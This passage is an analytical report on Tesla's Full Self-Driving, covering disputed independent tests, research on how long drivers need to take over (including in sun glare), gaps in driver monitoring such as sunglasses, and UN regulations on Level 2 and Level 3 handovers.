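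One of several objections from Tesla's supporters was that no human could have stopped in time. At 25 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 25 metres to stop, while a system that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs about 11. Whether the objection is right therefore depends on how far away the car was when the child mannequin appeared, which the published accounts do not specify. Even if it is right, it doesn't excuse passing the bus, because a driver who had stopped for the red lights would not have reached the mannequin.

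Others suggested that the car could tell a dummy from a real child, and at least one person posted a video of a Tesla on FSD stopping without trouble. Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* reports that the system had detected the mannequin and classed it as a pedestrian, which would mean it did not treat the figure as a dummy.

Engadget's *Tesla blows past stopped school bus and hits kid-sized dummies* points out that FSD requires a fully attentive driver. An attentive driver would have braked for the bus, so the test shows a mistake the driver has to catch but does not predict how often supervised cars will hit children.

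Much of the argument is about Dan O'Dowd, who founded The Dawn Project. He is also chief executive of Green Hills Software, which sells software to car brands, so he could gain commercially if Tesla's approach lost favour. Fortune (2022) reported that he had been accused of acting for rival carmakers and that Musk had called Green Hills' software "a pile of trash". Tesla's lawyers had demanded that The Dawn Project take down an earlier video. O'Dowd had also run for the US Senate with FSD as his only issue, and he wants regulators to ban the system from public roads.

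In 2022, Electrek, which often criticises Tesla, reported that his group had never engaged FSD Beta in the test behind one of its advertisements. If that was right, the group blamed the software for a human's driving. Electrek's report explains why people asked for proof that the system was on in the 2025 test, but it doesn't show that the 2025 result was wrong.

The failure to stop for the bus is the best-supported part of the result. The car failed to stop in all eight runs. If the runs were independent, the failure rate in that exact situation would be at least 69%, with 95% confidence. But they probably weren't independent, since the group used the same set-up each time. The scene was staged, but the Dawn Project says it recreated a 2023 crash in North Carolina that critically injured a child. The result applies to version 13.2.9, and Tesla has since released version 14.

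### AMCI's thousand miles

AMCI Testing sells evaluations to the car industry, but it does not sell lidar or campaign on the issue. Both supporters and critics of Tesla's camera-only system can cite its July 2026 result. The firm said the system has "dramatically improved", but warned that the improvement may lull drivers into supervising less closely and noted that FSD is still only a Level 2 system.

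Even if the test's roughly 1,000 fair-weather miles had included no dangerous events, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 330 miles. AMCI's announcement does not give the software version or the number of times the driver had to intervene, so nobody can compare the test directly with an earlier or later one. The firm has not yet reported on rain and fog, which it calls the "ultimate acid test."

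No 2026 test conducted specifically in sun glare appears to have attracted wide attention, although smaller ones may exist. Tesla still publicly answers complaints about glare mainly with Musk's statements, the two images and selected clips.

### Why the arguments don't end

Software changes faster than testers can publish, so supporters can dismiss almost any failure as out of date. The Cybertruck's success at the wall suggests they are sometimes right. The versions in these disputes run from 12.5.4.2 in March 2025 to 14.2.2.4 in February 2026. But a new version can also make performance worse. NHTSA says that Tesla's internal documents frequently use the term "regressions" as a measure of performance. In software, a regression usually means that something that used to work has stopped working. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its definition and any comparisons between versions.

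Even the version number can mislead, because "Version 14" covers both the full software and the Lite build for Hardware 3, and a success with one is weak evidence about the other. An update may also change how the car handles a dirty camera. According to NHTSA, Tesla's release notes for version 13.2.1 in December 2024 listed improvements to camera cleaning and the handling of obstructions. A clip that an owner recorded before that update therefore tells us little about a car that has it.

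The driver's actions can also cast doubt on a result. A hand on the wheel can end Autopilot, a foot on the accelerator can override braking, and a tester who brakes early hides what the car would have done. Testers can easily resolve many of these doubts by filming the pedals, steering wheel and screen together in one uncut shot that starts well before the system engages. Rober's raw footage settled whether Autopilot had been on, but a view of the wheel and pedals might have prevented the dispute over whether the driver or the car switched it off.

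Tesla could resolve more of these disputes than anyone else because its cars record driver inputs and the system's state, but it has released little of this data. Without it, outsiders can't check Tesla's explanation of a failed test. Tangermann writes that Tesla also reportedly asked NHTSA to redact whether Autopilot or FSD was in use in each crash reported since 2021.

The motives of both Tesla's critics and its defenders have drawn suspicion. Luminar and O'Dowd stood to gain from a Tesla failure, while Fortune estimated that success with FSD could bring Tesla an additional $50 billion or more a year in revenue. Tesla North, which defended the company in the dispute with Rober, earns commission from links on its pages and offers readers a discount on a new Tesla. Tesla's own demonstrations also have a poor record. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports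 a senior engineer's testimony that a 2016 promotional video showed the car stopping at a red light and accelerating at a green one, which the system could not do at the time.

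## How long does a driver need to take over, and does glare make it harder?

In experiments, drivers usually steer or brake within two or three seconds of an alert, but some take many times longer, and their steering may take more than half a minute to steady. A low sun probably slows drivers in working out what is on the road during a takeover, but the evidence is indirect because the main takeover experiments did not test glare. Sunlight can also make it harder for the car to check whether the driver is watching.

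### From the alert to steady control

A takeover has six steps:

1. The driver notices a chime, a message or a change in how the car moves.
2. She looks up from whatever held her attention.
3. She finds the lane and the other vehicles, and works out what is wrong.
4. She decides whether to brake, steer or carry on.
5. She moves her hands and feet to the controls and acts.
6. She corrects her steering and speed until the car is steady.

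The steps of a takeover overlap. A driver can grab the wheel while she is still searching for the danger, so the first touch may come well before she understands the scene. Researchers usually stop timing at that first touch. A common threshold is a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel or a brake pedal pressed to 10% of its travel. With a steering ratio of 15 to 1, for example, that 2-degree turn moves the front wheels only about 0.13 degrees.

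*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* treats the return to steady driving as a separate phase. It cites an experiment by Gruden and others in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. If takeover time were the only measure, those drivers would count as having responded successfully.

Definitions also vary. According to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, some research teams use "takeover time" for what others call "takeover reaction time." Two experiments that report "three seconds" may therefore have measured different things.

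### How long the first response takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results. It pools 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, who had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals when a request or a hazard required them to act. The 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

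The average takeover time was 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at higher levels. Level 2 drivers should be faster, since they are supposed to be watching the road already. But only 62 of the 520 averages came from Level 2, so most of this research is about drivers whom the system allowed to look away.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

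| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s longer | Six or more |
| Device held in the hand | 1.33 s longer | Six or more |
| Hands-free visual task | 0.29 s longer | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter | Six or more |
| Request to take over instead of none | 0.58 s shorter | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | 1.19 s longer | Four or five |
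| Other traffic present | 0.49 s longer | Four or five |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual message alone | 1.41 s shorter | Four or five |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s shorter | Four or five |

The effect of sound is relevant to Tesla's decision to remove the chime from its "FSD Degraded" alert. At 100 km/h, a car travels 39 metres in 1.41 seconds. The experiments tested explicit requests to take over rather than general warnings about poor visibility, so the delay could differ for Tesla's alert.

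Only 34 of the 520 averages came from takeovers without a request, although these are closest to a failure that FSD does not detect. They averaged 2.40 seconds, compared with 2.75 seconds with a request, which seems to contradict the table. This is probably because experiments without a request more often involved Level 2, where people responded faster anyway. Within the same experiment, drivers responded more slowly when the request was removed.

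Even that comparison may understate the delay in glare. Researchers time a driver's response to a silent failure from a clear event, such as the moment a stopped car comes into view. If the sun hides the car from both the camera and the driver, she cannot respond until she sees it, and timing her response from that moment leaves out the time she lost to glare.

### The slow responses matter most

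Three seconds can be too short for some drivers even when the average is 2.72 seconds. Suppose a group's takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. Half the drivers would respond within 2.5 seconds, but one in 20 would need more than 5 seconds, one in 100 more than 6.6 seconds and one in 1,000 more than 9 seconds.

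The standard deviation is invented, but Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer average takeover times also varied more. They warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and that their results cannot establish how much time is safe. The published averages also exclude people who never responded, so they understate how long drivers take.

Drivers take longer to resume control when the situation is not urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers either to read a newspaper or to monitor the system, then to take control when prompted. The drivers were between 20 and 52 years old and travelled at a simulated 70 mph, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). The requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, without any emergency.

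The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. Drivers who were reading took longer and varied more. Stanton argues that designers should accommodate the whole range instead of the average.

His advice is sound for a planned handover, such as leaving a motorway. But the person who took 25.7 seconds may have needed much less time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to intervene quickly from her motivation to do so. A sensible driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts her position first. In one experiment they cite, people given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, whereas in another, people who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds.

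Neither figure fits glare very well. The driver may have to act urgently, as with the stop sign, but she has no cue as obvious as a red sign to go by.

### Getting back to steady driving

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 37 drivers in the minute after an automated system switched off. The participants drove on a three-lane motorway with gentle curves in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. In one drive, the system switched off after every six minutes of use. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for at least 10 seconds. Each time, the driver steered for a minute before the system came back on.

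In both drives, people made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds, then many, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. The car's position in the lane followed a similar pattern. When the system switched off because the driver was looking away, their gaze also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

Merat and colleagues interpret roughly the first 10 seconds as a delay before drivers really resumed control. Alternatively, the car may have needed little steering because it was in the middle of its lane on a gentle road. The burst of corrections that followed is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that drivers had not yet adjusted to steering for themselves.

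A driver may be able to brake for a stopped car after two seconds, so these results do not mean that she is helpless for 40. *Getting the driver back into the loop*, a simulator study that compared 5-second and 50-second handovers, reports that earlier research found people can stabilise a car within a few seconds in simple traffic. Tactical decisions, such as whether to change lanes, benefit from more time. Driving towards a low sun in heavy traffic is not simple, so the longer times are probably more relevant there.

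### Looking at the danger without acting

A driver can keep her eyes on the road and still take over too late. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this on a track with a highly reliable system that drivers had to supervise. After about 30 minutes of uneventful driving, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the system did not respond to it.

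Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be from 18% to 39%. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told about the system's limits beforehand, but neither measure prevented the crashes. The drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the object and did not realise in time that they had to act.

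People on a test track may assume that the organisers won't let them get hurt, and a garbage bag looks less dangerous than a lorry. Both could make the share of crashes higher than it would be on a road. But these drivers also had a clear view and had used the system for only half an hour, which could make it lower.

The result explains why a warning matters even to a driver who is watching the road. When a more automated system issued a takeover request before a similar event on a test track, fewer drivers crashed. A driver who gets a request knows that the car will not handle the situation, which she cannot learn just by looking at the road. The drivers in the nine crashes under investigation may also have lacked this information.

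### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage a dangerous takeover safely, but participants know they cannot be hurt, so they may respond less urgently than they would on a road. Zhang and colleagues consider simulators better for finding out whether a condition speeds up or slows down a response than for measuring exact response times.

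Practice, by contrast, shortens takeover times. In 92 of the experiments, the same people went through several conditions, and a second takeover was about a second faster than the first. A driver whose FSD has never asked her to take over in low sun has not had this practice, and she does not know that she is about to have to take over.

A simulator with an ordinary projector also cannot reproduce the sun's brightness. A bright projected scene reaches perhaps a few hundred cd/m², while the sun on the horizon is around 600,000 cd/m². A white disc on the screen would hide part of the road, but it wouldn't scatter much light inside the driver's eyes. Researchers would need a powerful lamp or a test track in the evening sun to produce that scatter.

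### What the sun does to the driver

A standard formula estimates the luminance of the veil that scattered light in the eye spreads over the driver's view:

Lv = (10·E / θ²)·(1 + (A/70)⁴)

E is the light that reaches the eye from the sun, in lux. The angle between the sun and the driver's line of sight is θ, in degrees, and A is the driver's age in years. Halving the angle makes the veil four times as strong. The veil is about twice as strong for a 70-year-old as for a 30-year-old.

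Take the dark car from the earlier example, which has a contrast of 0.30 against the road without glare. If the sun sends 10,000 lux into the driver's eyes and the windscreen is perfectly clean, the contrast falls as follows:

| Angle between the sun and the car ahead | Driver aged 30 | Driver aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 5 degrees | 0.06 | 0.03 |

A sun visor can remove most of this veil by keeping direct sunlight out of the eyes. It works well when the sun is 10 degrees above the road but poorly when the sun is only 2 degrees up, as it was in the Arizona crash, because the visor would then block part of the road too. Sunglasses dim the car, the road and the veil equally, so they make the light more comfortable but do not restore the lost contrast. Polarised lenses can reduce reflections from a wet road more than ordinary sunglasses do.

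Glare therefore probably affects the third step of a takeover most. The driver can hear a chime and reach the wheel just as quickly, but she needs longer to find a faint car in a bright scene. If she first looks down to read a message on the screen, her eyes also have to readjust when she looks up. A short takeover time in glare could even be a bad sign if she brakes or swerves before seeing what is around her.

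Glare may help a driver take over faster if the low sun leads them to expect the camera to have trouble. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate a takeover request. This only works if drivers know that sunlight can blind the camera, and an owner who has read that FSD works in all conditions may not expect trouble.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time within experiments, but that result may not hold in glare, because older drivers see less well in glare to begin with. None of the 18 factors in their analysis describes light or visibility. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* varied visibility and the gap to the vehicle ahead during Level 3 takeovers, but it did not test sun glare. Results from fog would not transfer directly to glare, because fog does not dazzle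 the driver.

*Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight* (Redelmeier and Raza, 2017) examined 6,962 patients hospitalised after daytime crashes. The study compared the weather at the time and place of each crash with the weather there at the same hour a week earlier and a week later. The risk of a life-threatening crash was 16% higher in bright sunlight than in normal weather (95% confidence interval 9% to 24%).

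This design controls for differences between roads and times of day, but it measures bright weather instead of sun in the driver's eyes. The increase was greatest in the early afternoon, when the sun is usually too high to shine in drivers' eyes. Redelmeier and Raza suggest that bright light may distort people's judgement of distance. The 16% increase is therefore a poor estimate of the danger of driving into a low sun. It averages over cars heading in every direction, most of which had no sun ahead, so the risk for those that did could be much higher.

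Tesla's records may already contain some direct evidence. NHTSA has asked the company for the time between the last visibility alert and each crash, and for any data on the driver's engagement. Those times would show how much warning the drivers had, though only for takeovers that failed.

### Sunglasses and driver monitoring

Driver monitoring should detect an inattentive driver before she needs to take over. Most recent systems track her face and eyes with a cabin camera. Strong sunlight can overexpose one side of her face and leave the other in shadow, and it can shine directly into the camera, as GM's repair bulletins describe for Super Cruise. A lowered visor or a hat may also cover her eyes.

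Wearing sunglasses is a sensible response to glare, but it can prevent a camera from monitoring the driver's eyes. Electrek's *Tesla driver caught asleep at 100 km/h* quotes Tesla's manual as stating that camera-based monitoring "will not be activated" if sunglasses or a hat cover the driver's eyes. The same applies when the lighting is poor, something covers the camera or the driver is not looking forward. Some sunglasses let infrared light through, so an infrared camera may still see the eyes behind them.

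Electrek explains that when the camera cannot monitor the driver, Tesla's system checks for force on the steering wheel instead. This is much weaker evidence of attention, because a resting arm or a weight attached to the wheel can provide enough force while the driver looks at a phone. In the 2020 Model 3 tests, which used this older method, the reminders took about half a minute to appear, so a driver could look away for that long as a low sun came into view.

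Sunglasses can therefore make it harder for a car to monitor the driver's attention in sun glare, when she is most needed. Because the car can detect when its camera can't see her eyes, it could then require her to confirm more often that she is paying attention, or keep driver assistance from turning on while the sun is low.

Better eye tracking would help, but it would not have identified the 21 drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' test-track study, because their eyes were on the road.

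### The sleeping driver in British Columbia

On 5 July 2026, Carleigh King filmed a Tesla on Highway 1 in British Columbia whose driver appeared to be asleep. King, a passenger in another car, called the police. In Global News' *‘Mind-blowing’: Video reportedly shows driver asleep in self-driving Tesla on B.C. highway*, she says the woman was "definitely asleep at the wheel". The driver was wearing large sunglasses, and several news sites concluded that the glasses had defeated Tesla's driver monitoring.

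Accounts of the case mix what people saw with what reporters later inferred. MobileSyrup's *RCMP investigating B.C. Tesla driver who was seemingly asleep on the highway* says it inferred from the video that FSD was on, while Jalopnik's *Tesla FSD Foiled By Sunglasses On Driver Asleep At The Wheel* states this as fact.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The driver was asleep | King's account, and video of a slumped driver |
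| She wore large sunglasses | Visible in the video |
| Her hands were off the wheel | MobileSyrup says so; Jalopnik considers it unclear |
| The car was travelling at about 100 km/h | King's account, as Electrek reports it |
| Two children were in the car | King's account; not visible in the video, and police had not confirmed it |
| FSD was engaged | Reporters' inference |
| Sunglasses disabled the camera monitoring | Reporters' inference, based on Tesla's manual |

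Some kind of steering assistance was almost certainly on, because a car would not stay in its lane for long on a mountain highway with nobody steering. It could have been FSD or Tesla's simpler Autosteer. The sunglasses explanation is plausible, but the car may instead have already been sounding alerts that the driver slept through, or she may have fallen asleep only moments before King saw her. The car's logs could show which system was on and which explanation is right.

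There is also no sign that glare caused trouble for the car. The case matters because the manual describes a gap in monitoring that would exist even if the driver in the video was awake.

A short video can't show whether the driver fell asleep by accident or let herself doze because she relied on FSD. Jalopnik suggests that FSD may have saved her from a crash, which is probably right if she fell asleep by accident, since an ordinary car would have left the road. But if she dozed because she relied on the system, it helped create the danger.

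Police in the province reported two more cases that summer. BC Highway Patrol's *Two witnesses help police ticket sleeping Tesla driver on Highway #1* (2026) describes how officers used a video from 11 August to ticket a driver. BC Highway Patrol's *Video shows police diverting from another call* (2026) describes an officer who was on his way to a priority call on 27 August when he had to deal with a Tesla driver in rush-hour traffic with closed eyes and hands off the wheel. Three publicised cases are not enough to estimate how often this happens, and drivers also fall asleep in cars without driver assistance.

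Somebody who is asleep needs far more help to take over than a Level 2 system has to provide. In the 2025 simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, participants could sleep in a seat that reclined to 45 degrees while the car drove itself. When they had to take over, the seat rose, a voice told them they had 30 seconds, and a tone sounded every five seconds. The tone became continuous for the last five seconds, and then the car came to a standstill.

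### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

A driver whose car goes for weeks without a mistake sees less reason to keep watching it, and gets less practice at stepping in, than one who has to correct it every few minutes. Bauchwitz and Cummings describe how people who have little to do while supervising an automated system become bored and less alert. They cite a study in which attention could remain low even after the system switched off.

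For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) filmed 20 volunteers in cars with different driver-assistance features. After a month with a Volvo that could steer itself within the lane, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but the drivers used the cars in their everyday lives, which is a clear advantage over half an hour on a test track.

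Better software can still improve safety even if it makes the driver more likely to miss a moment when she needs to intervene. Suppose a system needs her once every 5 hours, or 200 times in 1,000 hours, and she misses 1% of those moments, or two. An improved version needs her only once every 50 hours, or 20 times in 1,000 hours. If she now misses 5% of them, the total falls to one. If she misses 10%, the total is still two, despite the tenfold improvement in the software.

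Averages of this kind hide the problem with glare. FSD may improve greatly on clear roads, where the driver learns to trust it, but much less when driving into the sun. After hundreds of easy hours, she would then trust the system just as much during the few minutes when it is least reliable. A driver who regularly commutes into the sunset could learn to trust it less in glare, but only if the car shows her when it is performing poorly.

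Monitoring can teach drivers to pay attention by applying a consistent rule. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, automation switched off for drivers who looked away, and by the third time about half of them had learned to keep it on by facing the road. However, a driver who is facing the road may still not be ready to act.

Tesla's drowsiness warning uses the cabin camera to detect yawning, long blinks and closed eyes, so sunglasses can weaken it too. According to Electrek, software update 2025.32.3 adds a message suggesting that the driver switch on FSD when the car detects signs of drowsiness. This might keep a tired driver in her lane for the next few minutes, but she would have to supervise the system when she is least able to do so. Advice to stop and rest would be safer, especially if she is driving towards a low sun.

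## What should a safe handover require?

A driver at 70 mph needs a warning almost five seconds before the car reaches an obstacle it has failed to detect, and earlier if she was distracted. Under UN rules, a Level 3 system normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds after it prompts the driver to take over. For Level 2 systems such as FSD, the UN requires only an "appropriate lead time", and the United States has no federal standard for the handover. The lack of a set warning time is a problem in glare because the driver may have no other sign that the camera can no longer see the road.

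### The UN rule for Level 2

Europe, Japan and many other countries approve cars under common rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its rule for Level 2, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), took effect on 22 September 2024. The driver remains responsible for the car at all times, but the original version of the rule also gives the carmaker duties relevant to glare.

UNECE requires the system to "aim to detect" its limits, which it calls system boundaries. UNECE uses "aim to" for things that a system can't always achieve, so failing to detect a limit does not automatically break the rule. If the system detects that it has passed a limit, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a way the driver can control. If it detects that it is approaching a limit, it must inform the driver with the "appropriate lead time", which UNECE does not specify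 in seconds.

UNECE lists light conditions among the possible limits a maker must consider. If the system cannot detect a limit the maker has declared, the maker must convince the approval authority that this doesn't make the system unsafe. That would be difficult to argue for sun glare after the crashes NHTSA has described.

The rule is less strict about the form of the alert. The manufacturer may use a visual message, a sound, a vibration or a combination, as long as the choice suits the circumstances, so a visual message alone might comply as a glare warning. UNECE also requires a sound or vibration once the car has reached its limits and starts to drift over a lane marking, but that is late for a warning about the camera.

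UNECE sets exact times only for a driver who stops paying attention. When the driver looks away from the road, each step must happen no later than the time shown in the table.

| Time since she looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask her to look at the road | 157 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 250 m |
| 13 s | Tell her to take control immediately | 407 m |
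| 18 s | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop | 563 m |

These steps are timed from when the driver looks away, not from when the camera loses its view. A driver who watches the road but expects the car to brake, like those who crashed in Victor and colleagues' track study, would trigger none of them. UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly detect this mental disengagement.

The rule also covers sunlight or sunglasses that hide the driver's eyes. The car may start assisting only if it can monitor her, but it may use her head position when it can't detect her gaze. If it later loses both, it may continue to assist but must not leave its lane.

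The approval authority runs each basic driving test at least twice. By the earlier formula for test runs, two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, so the authority has to rely heavily on the maker's evidence. It may demand more runs, and it must check some situations in which the system reaches its limits.

Amendments to the rule became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025), but the provisions most relevant to glare were still under discussion the following spring. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes a March draft that would change the requirements for behaviour at system limits. The site also lists a proposal from the May session of UNECE's working party on automated vehicles, with new wording on detecting those limits and on steering support when a car reaches them.

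Tesla has sought European approval for FSD through RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Approval under this rule would not by itself show how many seconds FSD gives a driver in glare, because the maker describes its warning strategy in documents for the authority. But UNECE also requires makers to publish free, clear information about what the car does when it reaches or exceeds its limits. Tesla's US manual gives drivers less information than this about FSD in direct sun.

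### The UN rule for Level 3

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver looks away. The first version, which took effect in January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty record, limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021).

The handover begins with a visual message and a sound or vibration. Within four seconds the car must strengthen the alert and include vibration unless the car is standing still. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving and may slow down. If the driver has not responded, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the first alert, normally braking at up to 4 metres per second squared until it stops. At 70 mph, the car would cover 313 metres in those ten seconds and another 122 metres while braking.

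Before the system gives up control, the car has to confirm that the driver is attentive as well as holding the wheel, for example by checking that she is looking at the road or the mirrors. The attention check is not required if she overrides the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops when the takeover request begins. After the takeover, the car may reduce its steering support gradually to help her get used to steering again. This makes sense because drivers in Merat and colleagues' simulator took more than half a minute to settle.

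UNECE also requires the system to check its detection range continuously and limit the car's speed so that it can always stop behind a stationary vehicle. If glare cut the range for detecting a stopped car to 60 metres, the system would have to slow the car until it could stop within 60 metres. In the crashes where FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, such a speed limit could have helped more than an alert.

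Even at Level 3, the car has to detect a problem before it can respond. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, UNECE requires a takeover request only "upon detection". In a severe failure, the car may begin its stop without waiting ten seconds.

### The United States, China and the rating programmes

No US federal standard specifies how a Level 2 system must return control to the driver, but NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds that a system's behaviour is a safety defect. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla which activities and hand positions it considers acceptable while FSD is on, how they affect a driver's ability to intervene, and what studies of reaction times it has. NHTSA also asks how much Tesla expected each relevant change to FSD to reduce crashes, and how much they fell afterwards.

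This approach lets NHTSA examine the whole system instead of one alert. But a carmaker designing a new system cannot look up how much warning is enough, and may find out only after people have been hurt. A recall of FSD would show other carmakers what NHTSA found unacceptable in one case, but it might not establish a minimum amount of warning.

In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, intended to take effect in 2027. Unlike a poor rating, which only warns buyers, a mandatory standard can keep a car off the market.

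The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has rated Level 2 systems on how well they keep drivers involved. It looks for systems that monitor the driver's eyes and hands, escalate alerts quickly, and slow the car automatically if the driver doesn't respond. In its first ratings, published in March 2024, it judged only one of 14 systems acceptable and 11 poor. Euro NCAP grades assisted driving by how much the system helps, how well it keeps the driver engaged, and what the car does when the driver or the system fails.

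Both programmes reward features that would help in glare, such as an alert the driver can hear or feel. But a system could handle a distracted driver well in clear light and still fail to detect that glare has blinded its camera.

### How many seconds does the driver need?

The warning has to cover the driver's response and the time lost to braking:

warning time = response time + speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

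At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), a driver who brakes 2.5 seconds after the alert travels 78 metres before braking. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 70 metres. The driver therefore needs 148 metres to stop, which the car would cover in 4.7 seconds at its original speed.

The table also covers a wet road, where the car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, and a driver who takes 5 seconds to respond. In the earlier illustration of takeover times, one driver in 20 took longer than 5 seconds. The last two rows assume that the car starts slowing at 2 metres per second squared as soon as it alerts the driver.

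| Situation at 70 mph | Distance needed | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s response, dry road | 148 m | 4.7 s |
| 2.5 s response, wet road | 201 m | 6.4 s |
| 5 s response, dry road | 227 m | 7.2 s |
| 5 s response, wet road | 279 m | 8.9 s |
| 2.5 s response, dry road, car already slowing | 121 m | 3.9 s |
| 5 s response, dry road, car already slowing | 164 m | 5.2 s |

These times start at the alert, so any delay in recognising the glare adds to them. With the 4.5-second delay between obstruction and alert in the earlier example, even the driver who takes 2.5 seconds would need 289 metres from the moment the glare began.

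The calculation also assumes that she can see the obstacle once she looks for it. If glare prevents that, she has to slow down until she can stop within the distance she can see. An alert that tells her to slow down because of the sun would therefore be more useful than one that only tells her to take the wheel.

The system cannot alert the driver to an obstacle it has missed, so it has to warn the driver when its detection range falls too far. At 70 mph on a dry road, the warning should come by the time the system can no longer reliably detect a stopped car 148 metres ahead. Testers could check this on a track. Allowing for a driver who takes 5 seconds to respond would raise the distance to 227 metres, which might be beyond the range of some cameras even in good light. Makers of cars with those cameras would have to lower the cars' top speed or fit a better sensor.

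### Seven candidate requirements

The table compares seven possible requirements for a handover with the two UN rules, using the original version of the Level 2 rule.

| Requirement | UN rule for Level 2 | UN rule for Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a degraded view early | Must aim to detect its limits | Must check its detection range continuously |
| Slow down before asking | No explicit duty to slow for poor visibility | Must adapt its speed to conditions |
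| Give an alert that the driver hears and feels | A visual message may be enough | Sound or vibration at once, vibration within 4 s |
| Keep control until the driver confirms | Must end assistance controllably; no confirmation needed | Yes, with exceptions for severe failures |
| Stop safely if nobody responds | Yes, if the car finds the driver disengaged | Yes |
| Block re-engagement while glare lasts | Yes, if the system detects that it is outside its limits | Yes, and an automatic stop also requires a restart |
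| Record every step | Crash notices and yearly totals | An on-board recorder of exchanges between system and driver |

**Early detection** is the best-supported measure, because every other measure depends on it and failure to detect an impaired camera view is part of the defect NHTSA alleges. At 70 mph, detecting the problem one second sooner gives the driver another 31 metres in which to respond. Unless the maker also improves the detector or adds another sensor, earlier detection causes more false alarms, which teach drivers to ignore warnings.

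**Slowing down** helps even if the driver never notices the alert. According to the table, gentle braking saves 27 metres for a driver who responds in 2.5 seconds and 63 metres for one who takes 5, so it helps most when the driver is slow to respond. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which sun glare slowed traffic, so a car that eased off would often match the vehicles around it. The danger is that a driver behind may be facing the same sun and fail to notice the brake lights, which is a reason to brake gently and early and to avoid a full stop where possible.

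**An audible and tactile alert** is cheap because cars already have speakers and many can vibrate the wheel or seat. In Zhang and colleagues' review, sound or vibration saved 1.41 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 44 metres. The benefit would probably be greater with sunlight on the screen. Drivers dislike repeated chimes, so the maker should reserve the loud alert for when the view ahead is no longer good enough for the car's speed.

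**Keeping control until the driver confirms** prevents the system from giving up control while she is still reaching for the wheel. No experiment has tested this in sun glare. The sun or her sunglasses may hide her eyes, making it hard for the car to confirm that she is attentive, so it needs another test, such as her head position together with deliberate steering. The car must also never resist a driver who wants control. At Level 2, UNECE limits the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag.

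**Stopping safely** is necessary when the driver is asleep or ill, but a car that stops in a live lane in low sun is an obstacle to the traffic behind it, as the stopped 4Runner was in the Arizona crash. Stopping on a hard shoulder is much safer. UNECE allows Level 3 systems to exceed 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during the stop. It also requires this ability on motorways for Level 2 systems that can propose or start lane changes. The side and rear cameras needed for changing lanes may have a good view, since they face away from the sun.

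**Blocking re-engagement** prevents a driver from switching the system back on seconds after it has returned control. The support for this comes more from reasoning than from experiments. A car that cannot detect the road adequately at 5:10 p.m. probably still can't at 5:11 on the same straight road. But on a long drive west, the block might last most of an hour and leave a tired driver without steering assistance. The maker could allow the system to return at a lower speed or after the camera has had a steady, clear view for, say, 30 seconds.

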